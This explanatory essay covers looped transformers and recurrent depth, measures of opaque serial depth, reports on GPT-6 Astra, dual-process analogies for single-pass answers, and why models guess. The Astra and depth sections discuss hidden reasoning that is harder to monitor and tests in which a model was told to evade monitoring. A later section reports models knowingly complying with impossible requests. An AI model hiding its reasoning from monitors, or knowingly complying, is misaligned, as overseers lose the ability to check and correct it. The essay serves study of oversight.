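Written reasoning and voting both give a model more passes through its layers, but each pass stays as deep as before. Developers can also deepen each pass by running some layers several times before the model picks its next token. Researchers call this design recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. It allows more serial computation per token, but the extra steps produce no readable text.

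### How a looped pass works

The idea dates from the Universal Transformer of 2018, which applied a single layer repeatedly. As Raschka explains, a small trained function also gave each position a halting probability after every round. The model added up these probabilities and stopped processing a position once the sum passed a threshold, so some positions could get one round and others four.

Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026, has a simpler loop. It sends the vectors through 22 layers, then sends the results through the same 22 layers again. Each full pass has 44 stages but requires storing the weights of only 22 layers. The second round still takes as much arithmetic as 22 new layers would. It also needs its own cache, which stores keys and values from earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that both the delay per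 token and the size of this cache grow with the number of loops.

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that can run for as many loops as the user chooses. It has eight layers. The first two turn the text into vectors. The next four form the loop, which starts from a random state and combines it with those vectors to produce a new state. After r loops, the last two layers turn the final state into probabilities for the next token. Counting repeats, a pass therefore runs 2 + 4r + 2 layers, or 132 for 32 loops.

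Every loop takes the vectors for the text as input again, which keeps the repeated computation stable. During training, the researchers chose the number of loops at random so the model would learn to work with many different loop counts.

A model can have loops without learning to use them. Geiping and colleagues abandoned two training runs before the successful one. In the second, the model predicted text equally well with 1 loop and with 32, because it had learned to ignore the state from the previous loop.

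### Feeding a hidden state back as the next input

Coconut, a method from Meta, also lets a model reason without writing, but it adds full passes through the model instead of repeating layers within one. After each pass, the model takes the final layer's vector at the last position and uses it as the next input in place of a token. The vector carries far more information than a token, and the model can repeat this step many times before it writes a word.

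The two methods can differ greatly in depth. A 64-layer model that runs all its layers twice has 128 stages between one token and the next. If it takes 1,000 Coconut steps instead, the longest chain without any text is 64,000 stages.

The full-bandwidth transformer, a design from August 2026, passes on both the written token and the vector. According to Raschka, this shortened a one-billion-parameter model's written reasoning on maths problems without reducing the model's accuracy. The reasoning was no longer shorter after the model was trained to follow instructions, and the researchers didn't test whether adding ordinary layers would have had the same effect.

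### When more loops stop helping

Huginn's accuracy rises quickly over the first few loops and then levels off. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on ARC-Challenge (the science test from Kurtulush's comparison) and HellaSwag (where the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene). Guessing would score 25 percent on both.

| Loops | Stages per pass | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
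|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 28.0 | 43.5 |
| 8 | 36 | 35.2 | 58.5 |
| 16 | 68 | 37.7 | 64.7 |
| 32 | 132 | 38.2 | 65.2 |

Going from 16 to 32 loops adds 64 stages but raises the score by only half a point. Results on school maths and programming problems kept improving up to a higher number of loops than results on HellaSwag did. To check whether the loops caused the gains, Geiping and colleagues trained a matching model without loops on the same 180 billion tokens. The looped model was about five times as accurate on GSM8K's maths problems, but the two models were closer on questions that mostly require recalling scientific facts.

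Ouro, a pair of models that Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, can also decide when to stop. The smaller model has 24 layers and the larger has 48, and both run the whole stack up to four times. After each loop t, a small component called the exit gate gives a probability λ_t of stopping there. The probability of having stopped by loop n, for n below the maximum, is

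1 − (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λ_n)

and the model uses the first loop at which this passes a chosen threshold. If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the totals are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.84, so the model stops after two loops at a threshold of 0.5 and after three at 0.8. The researchers trained the gate to continue when another loop would noticeably improve the prediction. On MMLU, the general knowledge test, the smaller model scored about 66 percent with 2.5 loops on average, compared with 67 percent with all four. Raschka notes that the released program computes all the loops before choosing one, so users of that version don't save any computation.

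Zhu and colleagues started training with eight loops but switched to four when training became unstable. They later tested the models with one to eight loops. The last two columns of the table show results for a version of the larger model that also writes out its reasoning, and every token it writes goes through the given number of loops. OlympiadBench and AIME'25 contain competition problems.

| Loops | MMLU, smaller model | MMLU, larger model | OlympiadBench | AIME'25 |
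|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 51.6% | 19.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 67.6% | 68.6% | 40.7% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 73.6% | 75.6% | 50.7% |
| 4 | 67.5% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 50.3% |
| 6 | 65.8% | 73.8% | 69.2% | 46.0% |
| 8 | 64.5% | 72.2% | 39.3% | 24.3% |

The larger model was trained to use four loops, and with eight it gets about half as many competition problems right. It also scores low with one loop, but an ordinary 48-layer model might do better, because this one learned to spread its computation over four loops.

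### Why loops can help even at equal depth

In a more controlled test, Zhu and colleagues trained small models to evaluate expressions such as (a × b) + c, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. The models had to answer without writing any steps. The table shows their accuracy on expressions with 10, 16 and 24 operations.

| Design | Stages | 10 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, run once | 2 | 21.5% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
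| 2 layers, run 6 times | 12 | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 layers, run 4 times | 12 | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 6 layers, run twice | 12 | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 12 layers, run once | 12 | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

The two-layer model improved greatly when it could run its layers six times, so extra depth helped. But three layers run four times have the same 12 stages as 12 different layers run once, so depth can't explain why the looped model did so much better on the longest expressions. The 12 different layers have more weights and could in principle compute everything the looped model can. The looped model probably did better because evaluating an expression means repeating the same kind of operation, which it has to learn only once. As in Bai and colleagues' multiplication experiment, what a model learns in limited training matters as well as its depth.

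Repeating layers doesn't let a model store more facts. In tests with invented biographies, models stored about two bits per parameter with or without loops. Looped models were better at combining facts, though, possibly because a second loop returns to the layers where a fact is stored.

It is less clear that loops can replace written steps. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) looked for intermediate results inside Huginn as it did arithmetic and found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning, though the method could have missed it. When the researchers suppressed Huginn's written reasoning on GSM8K, extra loops didn't make up for the loss. With written reasoning, Huginn scored 24.9 or 38.1 percent, depending on how strictly they marked the answer's format. Huginn was a university project with limited training, so larger models may use their loops better.

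### What loops and written steps can do in theory

Xu and Sato (2025), in *To CoT or To Loop?*, compare looping with written reasoning by representing a calculation as a network of small operations. As with circuits, the network's size is the number of operations, and its depth is the length of the longest chain in which each operation depends on the one before. Written reasoning can work through the network one operation per token, as in Li and colleagues' proof, so the number of tokens grows with the size. In each loop, a looped model can do every operation whose inputs are ready, so the number of loops it needs grows only with the depth.

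Combining 1,024 shuffles, for example, takes 1,023 operations but has a depth of 10, because pairs of shuffles can be combined in parallel. A model that writes out each result needs about a thousand tokens, while a looped model needs a number of loops proportional to the depth.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) makes this result exact for models that compute with log n bits of precision. With about (log n)^k loops, a looped transformer can solve exactly the problems in TC^k, the class for majority-gate circuits whose depth grows as (log n)^k. A transformer that writes out the same number of steps can solve only problems in TC^(k−1), one class lower. The results for Coconut are the same as for loops. In an example from Xu and Sato's earlier paper, about (log n)² loops are enough to solve systems of linear equations. If certain unproven assumptions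 about circuits hold, (log n)² written steps are not enough.

The comparison favors loops in some ways. The vectors can get much longer as the input grows, and each input length can have its own weights. A loop also recomputes every position in the text, while a written step computes only one new position. Xu and Sato argue that counting a loop and a written step equally is still fair if we care about waiting time, because chips can process many positions at once.

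Written reasoning has an advantage when a task calls for random choices. For example, counting exactly how many ways there are to colour a map so that neighbouring countries differ can be intractable, but for some problems of this kind a program can get a good estimate by building many random solutions piece by piece. A model can do the same by sampling its written tokens. Loops and Coconut steps involve no random draws, and Xu and Sato prove that written reasoning can approximately sample from some distributions that loops and Coconut steps cannot. A looped model that also writes out its reasoning can use both loops and random sampling.

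### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

At the start of September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique, recurrent depth, had improved the model's performance but would make less of its thinking visible.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not confirm or deny in that statement that Astra has loops. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, adds that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looped layers to keep the model's reasoning legible. This implies that Astra has some loops, but Kahn was paraphrasing. Raschka, writing later in September, found no official confirmation,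 and OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, doesn't mention loops.

The number of loops is guesswork. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra has them, but notes that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. He credits most of Astra's improvement to better training and data. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) suggests that OpenAI's previous models may have been as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep. Even an exact figure for the depth wouldn't reveal the number of loops, because 60 layers run twice and 30 layers run four times both give 120 stages.

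### Is a looped pass still a pass of fixed depth?

A model that always runs its layers twice still has a fixed depth. If Astra has L layers and runs them k times, each pass has k × L stages however hard the question is, and the TC0 theorem applies as it does to an ordinary model. The same is true of GLM-5.4, which runs its middle layers twice. An exit gate makes the number of stages vary from token to token, but the maximum remains fixed. A looped model can go beyond TC0 without written steps only if the number of loops grows with the input length (assuming the larger circuit classes really are larger).

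"Single pass" is still accurate if it means one run from the input to the next token, even though that run repeats some layers.

Sharing a cache between loops to save memory can break this pattern. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro can keep only the fourth loop's cache while it writes, which cuts cache memory to a quarter. The smaller model's accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 78.92 to 78.85 percent. But the first loop at a new token then reads vectors that the fourth loop produced at earlier tokens. Information can therefore travel from late stages back to early ones without becoming text, and the longest hidden chain grows with every token. Sheffield and colleagues describe this kind of cache sharing as a very large increase in depth. A model that did this over a long text would probably be far more than twice as deep as GPT-4, so Pachocki's statement is evidence that Astra doesn't share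 its cache this way.

### Counting the steps that produce no text

To compare such designs, Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation that a model can do without passing through readable text. They define a network's depth as that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function and isn't enormously larger than the network. Each gate in the circuit either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one.

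They work through a network that takes one number as input, has two hidden layers of four units each, and outputs one number:

- In the first layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and sets negative results to zero. This takes 2 steps.
- In the second layer, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights in parallel (1 step), adds them in pairs (2 steps) and sets negative results to zero (1 step), for a total of 4.
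- The output unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds them in pairs (2 steps), for a total of 3.

The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The same method gives these upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models at the longest input each one accepts:

| Model | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

These step counts are upper bounds, because a shallower circuit may exist. Finding the shallowest one is usually too hard, so the researchers build one that works and count its steps.

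If a model runs all its layers k times, the bound is about k times as high. Coconut multiplies the bound by the number of hidden steps. If a model can store unreadable vectors in a permanent memory and build on them later, the number of layers and tokens no longer sets a limit.

### Redwood Research's version

The answer depends on what counts as readable text. Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Redwood Research, proposed a stricter definition on Redwood's blog in September 2026 and published it as a paper in November. They call the result NLS depth. A written token ends a hidden chain only if three conditions hold:

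- The model first learned to produce such tokens by imitating material that people can understand, such as text or code.
- Developers haven't added new kinds of output, such as vectors or invented symbols.
- Developers haven't changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a different kind of data.

They also allow each gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can do several of the steps that Brown-Cohen and colleagues count separately. For Gemma 3 1B, they get 73 steps for each of 22 layers that look back over a short stretch of text, 79 for each of 4 layers that look back over all of it, and 32 to choose the token:

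22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

This is less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated for the same model. The difference comes from the counting rules, so comparing two models requires counting both in the same way.

A company can calculate NLS depth before it trains a model, because it depends only on the model's design and planned training method. Sheffield and colleagues found no open text-reasoning model with a depth above 17,000. They estimate that depth will grow by about 22 percent a year if current trends continue, doubling every three to four years. Running every layer twice would double a model's depth immediately.

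### Why depth doesn't measure ability

Depth limits how many hidden steps a model can carry out in sequence, but a model may use far fewer. In an abandoned training run, Huginn did no better with 32 loops than with one. Bai and colleagues' two-layer models all had the same depth, but some got almost every multiplication right and others got almost none right.

Some deep computations also can't contribute much to reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model with 61 layers, performs two series of normalisation steps in each layer. Each series adds about 100 to the count, for a total of about 12,200 (61 × 2 × 100). But each series works on only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so Sheffield and colleagues regard the model's high score as a flaw in their measure.

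A large model can also have a low bound. Using an automatic calculator, Brown-Cohen and colleagues got a bound of 4,096 for a design with 91 billion parameters that uses only some of them for each token. The same calculator gave 5,728 for Gemma 3 1B, though for a much longer input. To find out what a model can do without writing, researchers still need tests like those Greenblatt and Subramani ran. Sheffield and colleagues intend NLS depth to complement such tests.

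### More accuracy per token, less reasoning to read

Supporters of looping expect it to make models more capable for their size. Ouro's smaller model, with 1.4 billion parameters, did about as well as an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model on most tests, although the two had different training data. Geiping and colleagues also hope that hidden reasoning can handle kinds of thinking that are hard to put into words, such as spatial thinking.

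The savings look smaller in stricter comparisons. Raschka describes SMELT, a September 2026 study that compared looped and ordinary models with about the same number of parameters, computation per token and cache size. The looped models needed 6.8 to 18 percent less training computation to predict text equally well. Kahn mentions studies with savings of 50 to 90 percent but doesn't say what they held equal.

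Critics worry about losing a way to check what models are doing. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps. According to OpenAI, Astra still seems to have trouble hiding the reasoning that complex tasks need. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

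Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the change comes from loops. Pachocki expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor for reasons that don't depend on layer design. Raschka points out that more capable models often need fewer written steps, with or without loops. Sheffield and colleagues consider greater depth a plausible contributor to the change.

A model with twice the depth would still do most long reasoning in text. A chain of 64,000 stages takes at least 1,000 tokens if each pass has 64 stages, and at least 500 if each has 128. With 100 loops of 64 layers, ten tokens could be enough. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were more worried about later models with many more loops than about Astra, because they expect other companies to adopt the technique and extend it.

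## Is a single pass like human intuition?

People also answer some questions immediately and work through others step by step. Psychologists explain this difference with dual-process theories, which AI researchers have borrowed to compare a single-pass answer with intuition and written reasoning with deliberation. If the comparison holds, decades of research on human mistakes could help predict where a single pass goes wrong and whether writing out the steps will correct the error.

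### Fast and slow thinking

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made the idea of two systems of thinking famous in a 2011 book. In his account, System 1 quickly and effortlessly produces answers from associations and rules of thumb, while System 2 calculates slowly and with effort. People rely on System 1 by default, and System 2 only sometimes corrects it.

In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, then x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so the ball costs 5 cents.

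*Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) defines the two kinds of thinking more carefully. Deliberation needs working memory, the limited store that holds information while we use it, and lets us reason about imagined situations separately from real ones. Intuition runs automatically and doesn't need working memory. It is typically fast, but speed isn't part of the definition, and either kind of thinking can produce right or wrong answers. The paper also drops the names System 1 and System 2 because they suggest that the brain contains exactly two systems.

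AI researchers also use these names. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) cites Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues among those who argue that a complete account of intelligence must include both systems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls the pair a useful metaphor but warns against treating the systems as sharply separate modules.

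Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, applied dual-process theory to the forward pass. They describe generating each token as automatic, like System 1, and compare written reasoning to people using a notepad. Under Evans and Stanovich's definition, the notepad matters more than the extra time because it partly serves as working memory.

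### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Hagendorff and colleagues tested 455 people and ten OpenAI models on new versions of three classic puzzles, with 50 versions of each. The first was the bat-and-ball problem. The second was to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 parts if 5 machines make 5 parts in 5 minutes. In the third, something doubles every day and fills a space in 60 days, and the task is to work out when the space was half full. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the right answer is 59.

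| | Tempting wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 38% |
| GPT-3 (curie) | 21% | 15% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 80% | 5% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% |

The remaining answers were wrong in other ways. The smallest models mostly misunderstood the questions, so the human-like error appeared only in more capable models. In an earlier version of the study, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) removed the statement that the quantity doubles or triples. GPT-3 then got 98 percent of those puzzles right, as we would expect if it divided the number of days whether or not the statement was there.

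Most ChatGPT answers included written steps, so the researchers tested whether the steps explained the improvement. When they told ChatGPT-4 to give the shortest possible answer without explanation, its accuracy fell only from 95 to 88 percent, and it gave the tempting wrong answer 10 percent of the time, up from 0. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy didn't change significantly. Asking the older davinci-003 to use algebra raised its accuracy from 5 to 28 percent and cut the tempting wrong answers from 80 to 29 percent. But its other mistakes rose from 15 to 43 percent because it often set up or solved the equations badly.

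Most of ChatGPT-4's advantage therefore came from better single-pass answers. Examples alone could produce a similar change. Adding two solved machine puzzles to the prompt raised davinci-003's accuracy on that type from 2 to 92 percent, though this is less impressive than it sounds because the right answer just repeats the time given in the question. The researchers couldn't say where ChatGPT's improvement came from because OpenAI hadn't published enough about its training.

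These models are now several generations old, but newer ones still get less familiar trick questions wrong. In February 2026, a question spread on social media asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but only 5 of 53 models answered correctly every time in a follow-up test. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that seven open models assigned to "walk" and "drive" when they had to answer without reasoning. Six of the models gave "walk" the higher probability in all six wordings of the question.

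The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop. The preference for walking fell along a similar curve in both cases. Needing the car made the models more inclined to drive at every distance, but the six models switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. This resembles a human rule of thumb, in which an obvious cue outweighs an unstated condition. The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving, but it had only a weak preference for walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away, so its right answer is poor evidence that it took the car into account differently.

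### Do people have two systems?

Some psychologists doubt that human thinking divides neatly into System 1 and System 2. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in 2018 that the features attributed to each system don't reliably occur together. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* describes their example of the bat-and-ball problem, where the intuitive answer is 10 cents. The thought of 10 cents is uncontrollable, a System 1 feature, since no experiment has made people think of 8 or 13 cents instead. But it is also intentional, a System 2 feature, because it occurs only to someone who is trying to solve the problem.

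Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues (2018) replied in *The Insidious Number Two* that the critique attacks assumptions current theorists have already rejected. Evans and Stanovich had conceded in 2013 that most of the listed features don't always go together. The reply defends these theorists' narrow definition, but not the popular version, in which everything fast is intuitive and error-prone.

De Neys (2023), one of the theory's defenders, has since rejected its assumption that intuition cannot produce some answers, in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*. In the experiments he reviews, participants gave a first answer under time pressure or while memorising something else, and then had as long as they wanted to reconsider. Those who ended up with the right answer had usually given it the first time. In one of the largest studies, such constraints lowered accuracy on classic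 problems only from 62 to 52 percent. De Neys accepts that no experiment can rule out quick deliberation before the first answer.

His review also reports that people who give the tempting answer tend to take longer and feel less confident than on a similar problem without a trap, so they seem to register the conflict even though they don't act on it.

The bat-and-ball results for ChatGPT-4 fit this newer account better than Kahneman's. If right answers required deliberation, forbidding written steps should have brought back most of the tempting wrong answers, but it didn't. An immediate right answer from a model is no more surprising than one from a person who has learned to spot the trick in this kind of puzzle.

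### More passes, but no second system

The same layers of a transformer produce both its written reasoning and its final answer, so it has no separate system for deliberation. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes human thinking in a similar way, with intuition as a short chain of completions and deliberation as a long one. If that is right, people don't have a separate system either, but most psychologists' theories are more complicated than this.

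*Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a design with a real second module. One network predicts tokens, another is meant for abstract reasoning, and the two exchange vectors. A single network with the same number of hidden steps did nearly as well, and sometimes just as well. The researchers found no sign of deliberate reasoning in the second module, though they think a different way of exchanging information might work.

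A forward pass also differs from human intuition in what it can do. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45 percent of Greenblatt's competition problems without writing anything before its answer, and GPT-6 Astra can combine four or five facts in one pass. A person would normally have to keep intermediate results in mind to solve such problems, which counts as deliberation under Evans and Stanovich's definition. So we can't infer what a single pass can do from what people can do without deliberating.

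Another difference is that people slow down when a question contains a trap, while an ordinary transformer runs the same number of layers with or without one. Any conflict can show up only in its vectors and next-token probabilities. People can also decide for themselves to think again, but training and user settings typically determine how much a model reasons, as Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*.

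It isn't clear that people have a good way to decide when to deliberate either. In the usual theory, System 2 takes over when its answer conflicts with the intuitive one. But De Neys objects that System 2 would already have to be active to produce that answer, so the conflict can't be what activates it.

### Brains use feedback even at a glance

Even very fast human judgments probably take more than one pass through the brain. The best-studied case is recognising an object at a glance. According to *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, people and monkeys can do this accurately after seeing an image for less than 100 milliseconds. Signals from the eye travel through a series of visual areas, each feeding the next. *Beyond core object recognition* describes easy recognition as largely a single forward sweep through these areas, which is close to a transformer's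 forward pass.

The visual areas also have many connections that don't run forward. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* reports at least one of these for every forward connection, and describes the system as highly recurrent, meaning that activity keeps returning through the same circuits. Feedback can reach the area below in as little as 10 milliseconds, according to *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions*. Our eyes move about every 200 to 250 milliseconds, which leaves time for many exchanges between movements.

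This feedback seems to matter most when an object is partly hidden or hard to make out. Kar and colleagues found in 2019 that recognising hard images depends on it. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* reports that when people saw each image for less time, the first wave of brain activity peaked earlier, but information about what kind of object it was peaked later. The researchers conclude that recurrent activity took extra time to make up for the shorter view.

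An ordinary transformer has no such feedback within a pass, and a looped one with a fixed number of loops can't use more steps on a harder input. The vision experiments make it unlikely that "fast" in people means the same as "one pass" in a model, though they don't show how many rounds of feedback the brain needs for a verbal puzzle.

### Which mistakes does the analogy predict?

The analogy correctly predicts that immediate answers will often follow an obvious cue, as they did in the bat-and-ball and car-wash tests. It also predicts that written reasoning will help when a question has a definite answer that a model can work out in steps. Halimeh and colleagues asked six recent models to count the letters in words, a task Kahneman used as an example of System 2 thinking. Accuracy rose from 80.3 percent with reasoning off to 99.3 percent with reasoning set to high, mostly because the models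 did better on invented words, which they couldn't have memorised.

Comparing a single pass to human intuition is a poor guide to biases in judgment. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven models on 30 management decisions, each in a neutral version and one with an irrelevant detail known to sway people. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce the effect of these details in any model, as it should have if reasoning worked like deliberation. Models with reasoning were on average slightly more biased than those without, though the difference could be chance.

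The direction of the biases is even harder to explain as human-like intuition. Only anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it, worked the way it does in people. Four of the other five biases tended to go the opposite way in all seven models. Each bias was tested with only five decisions, so some of these reversals are uncertain. GPT-5.1 wrote fewer than 120 tokens of reasoning on average, so the test doesn't show what much longer reasoning would do.

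Reasoning can also change what influences a model. In their main experiment, Halimeh and colleagues had 3,600 AI agents shop for groceries, choosing between two products in each of six categories. Preselecting a product raised its share from about 50 percent to 92 percent without reasoning and 86 percent with it. Labelling a product as having the highest customer satisfaction raised its share to 96 percent without reasoning and 98 percent with it. The researchers count both as undue influence, but satisfaction ratings are useful to shoppers, so the increase from 96 to 98 percent isn't clearly a mistake.

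Models can also notice a trap in writing and still fall into it, which the classic theory doesn't explain because it attributes wrong answers to a lack of deliberation. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 impossible requests, such as buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain, and added numbers that invite a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided 54.8 percent of the traps. GLM-5.1 refused 27 percent of the requests, but on another 44 percent it recognised the problem and complied anyway. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers kept the requests that had fooled a strong reasoning model.

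The models usually had the knowledge they needed. When Wu and colleagues took cases of knowing compliance from four models and asked those models about the underlying fact without the task, more than 90 percent of the answers were right. This resembles De Neys's finding that people sense a conflict and still give the tempting answer more than it resembles a simple failure to think.

A specific instruction may help more than a longer chain of reasoning. Both models that Wu and colleagues tested avoided a larger share of traps when told to check first whether a task was possible. In Kraishan's study, having the models restate every number in the prompt reduced anchoring on all five decisions, but five is too few to rule out chance. Li, Zhang and colleagues paired each question with a version in which the hidden condition no longer applied, for example by replacing a heavy couch with a lamp.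 The general instruction to "think step by step" hardly changed how well four models told the two versions apart. At least one of the four, DeepSeek R1, already reasons at length by default, so the instruction had little to add for that model.

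## How far can an answer be trusted, with or without written reasoning?

A user can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether the model ran out of steps or never stored the fact it needed. Written reasoning can help in the first case by adding steps, but it can't supply a fact the model never stored.

### Missing steps and missing facts

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions and found both kinds of error. One question was who would have been British prime minister when Princess Diana was ten, if she had been born three years earlier. With a budget of 256 reasoning tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out only the new birth year, 1958, and answered "Harold Macmillan". With 512 tokens, it also worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968, and correctly answered "Harold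 Wilson". The model had stored the dates it needed, but 256 tokens were too few to use them.

Another question was when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, a society for AI research. With little reasoning, the open model gpt-oss-20b considered several years and answered "I don't know". With much more reasoning, it answered "2005", but the right answer is 1993. A model that hasn't stored this date can't work it out from other facts.

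Zhao and colleagues proved that reasoning alone can't fix this. Let A be the right answer, M the trained model and R its final response, and let I measure in bits how much one of them reveals about another. If the model has no outside sources, then

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M)

however many tokens it writes. If m answers are equally likely, it follows that

probability of missing the right answer ≥ 1 − (I(A; M) + 1) / log₂ m

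For a birthday that never appeared in the training data, I(A; M) is 0 and m is 365, so the model misses at least 88 percent of the time. (The bound is loose, since a blind guess is wrong 99.7 percent of the time.)

Reasoning can help when it brings in new information. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini questions about hard-to-find facts, with and without a search tool. With search, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2 to 53.0 percent and cut wrong answers from 16.6 to 8.0 percent. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

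Other errors come from how a model receives text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and told to give only the number, answered "2" or "3" in all ten trials. The tokenizer splits the word into pieces such as D, EEP, SEE and K, so the model doesn't receive the letters one by one. The reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and counted one D. Counting eight letters takes very little depth, so the written steps probably helped mainly by turning the tokens into letters.

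### Why models guess

A model that lacks a fact could output "I don't know", but training encourages guessing. Kalai and colleagues start with the base model, which has learned only to imitate its training text. Any such model can be used to classify statements, by counting a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. A base model that rarely produced false statements would therefore also classify statements accurately. They prove that the rate of false statements is at least about twice the error rate of this classification, as long as there are many possible false answers and the model's probabilities match the training data.

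Birthdays follow no pattern, so the judge can't do well on those it has hardly seen. Kalai and colleagues show that a model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, we would expect a base model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The proof makes no assumption about the number of layers, so a deeper model would have the same problem.

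Later training could teach models to say "I don't know", but common tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for such an answer. On those benchmarks, a model with a 10 percent chance of being right scores an average of 0.1 points by guessing and nothing by saying it is unsure. User approval may add to the problem. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that people who rate answers tend to prefer those that agree with them.

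Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90 percent, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80 percent sure then expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point for answering, so it does better to decline and score 0. This makes honesty the best strategy only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right.

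### Factual answers with reasoning on and off

Written reasoning corrects some factual answers and makes others wrong. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models the same trivia questions with reasoning off and on in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*. The table shows the percentage of all questions in each group.

| Model size | Wrong both times | Wrong, then right with reasoning | Right, then wrong with reasoning | Right both times |
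|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 63.0 | 12.3 | 5.4 | 19.3 |
| 8B | 36.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 44.7 |
| 32B | 28.6 | 10.2 | 6.3 | 54.9 |

Reasoning raised the largest model's accuracy from 61.2 to 65.1 percent, but about one in ten of the answers it got right without reasoning became wrong. The reasoning in these cases often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". Some answers might change between two runs in the same mode, so reasoning itself may have changed fewer answers than the table shows.

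Zhao and colleagues found that switching reasoning on usually reduced wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of wrong answers fell by 9.6 points for GPT-5 and by 47.1 points for Qwen3-8B. But Qwen3-8B didn't get more questions right, so almost all of its improvement must have come from declining to answer more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more wrong answers with reasoning, partly because it had declined to answer more than 58 percent of the questions without reasoning.

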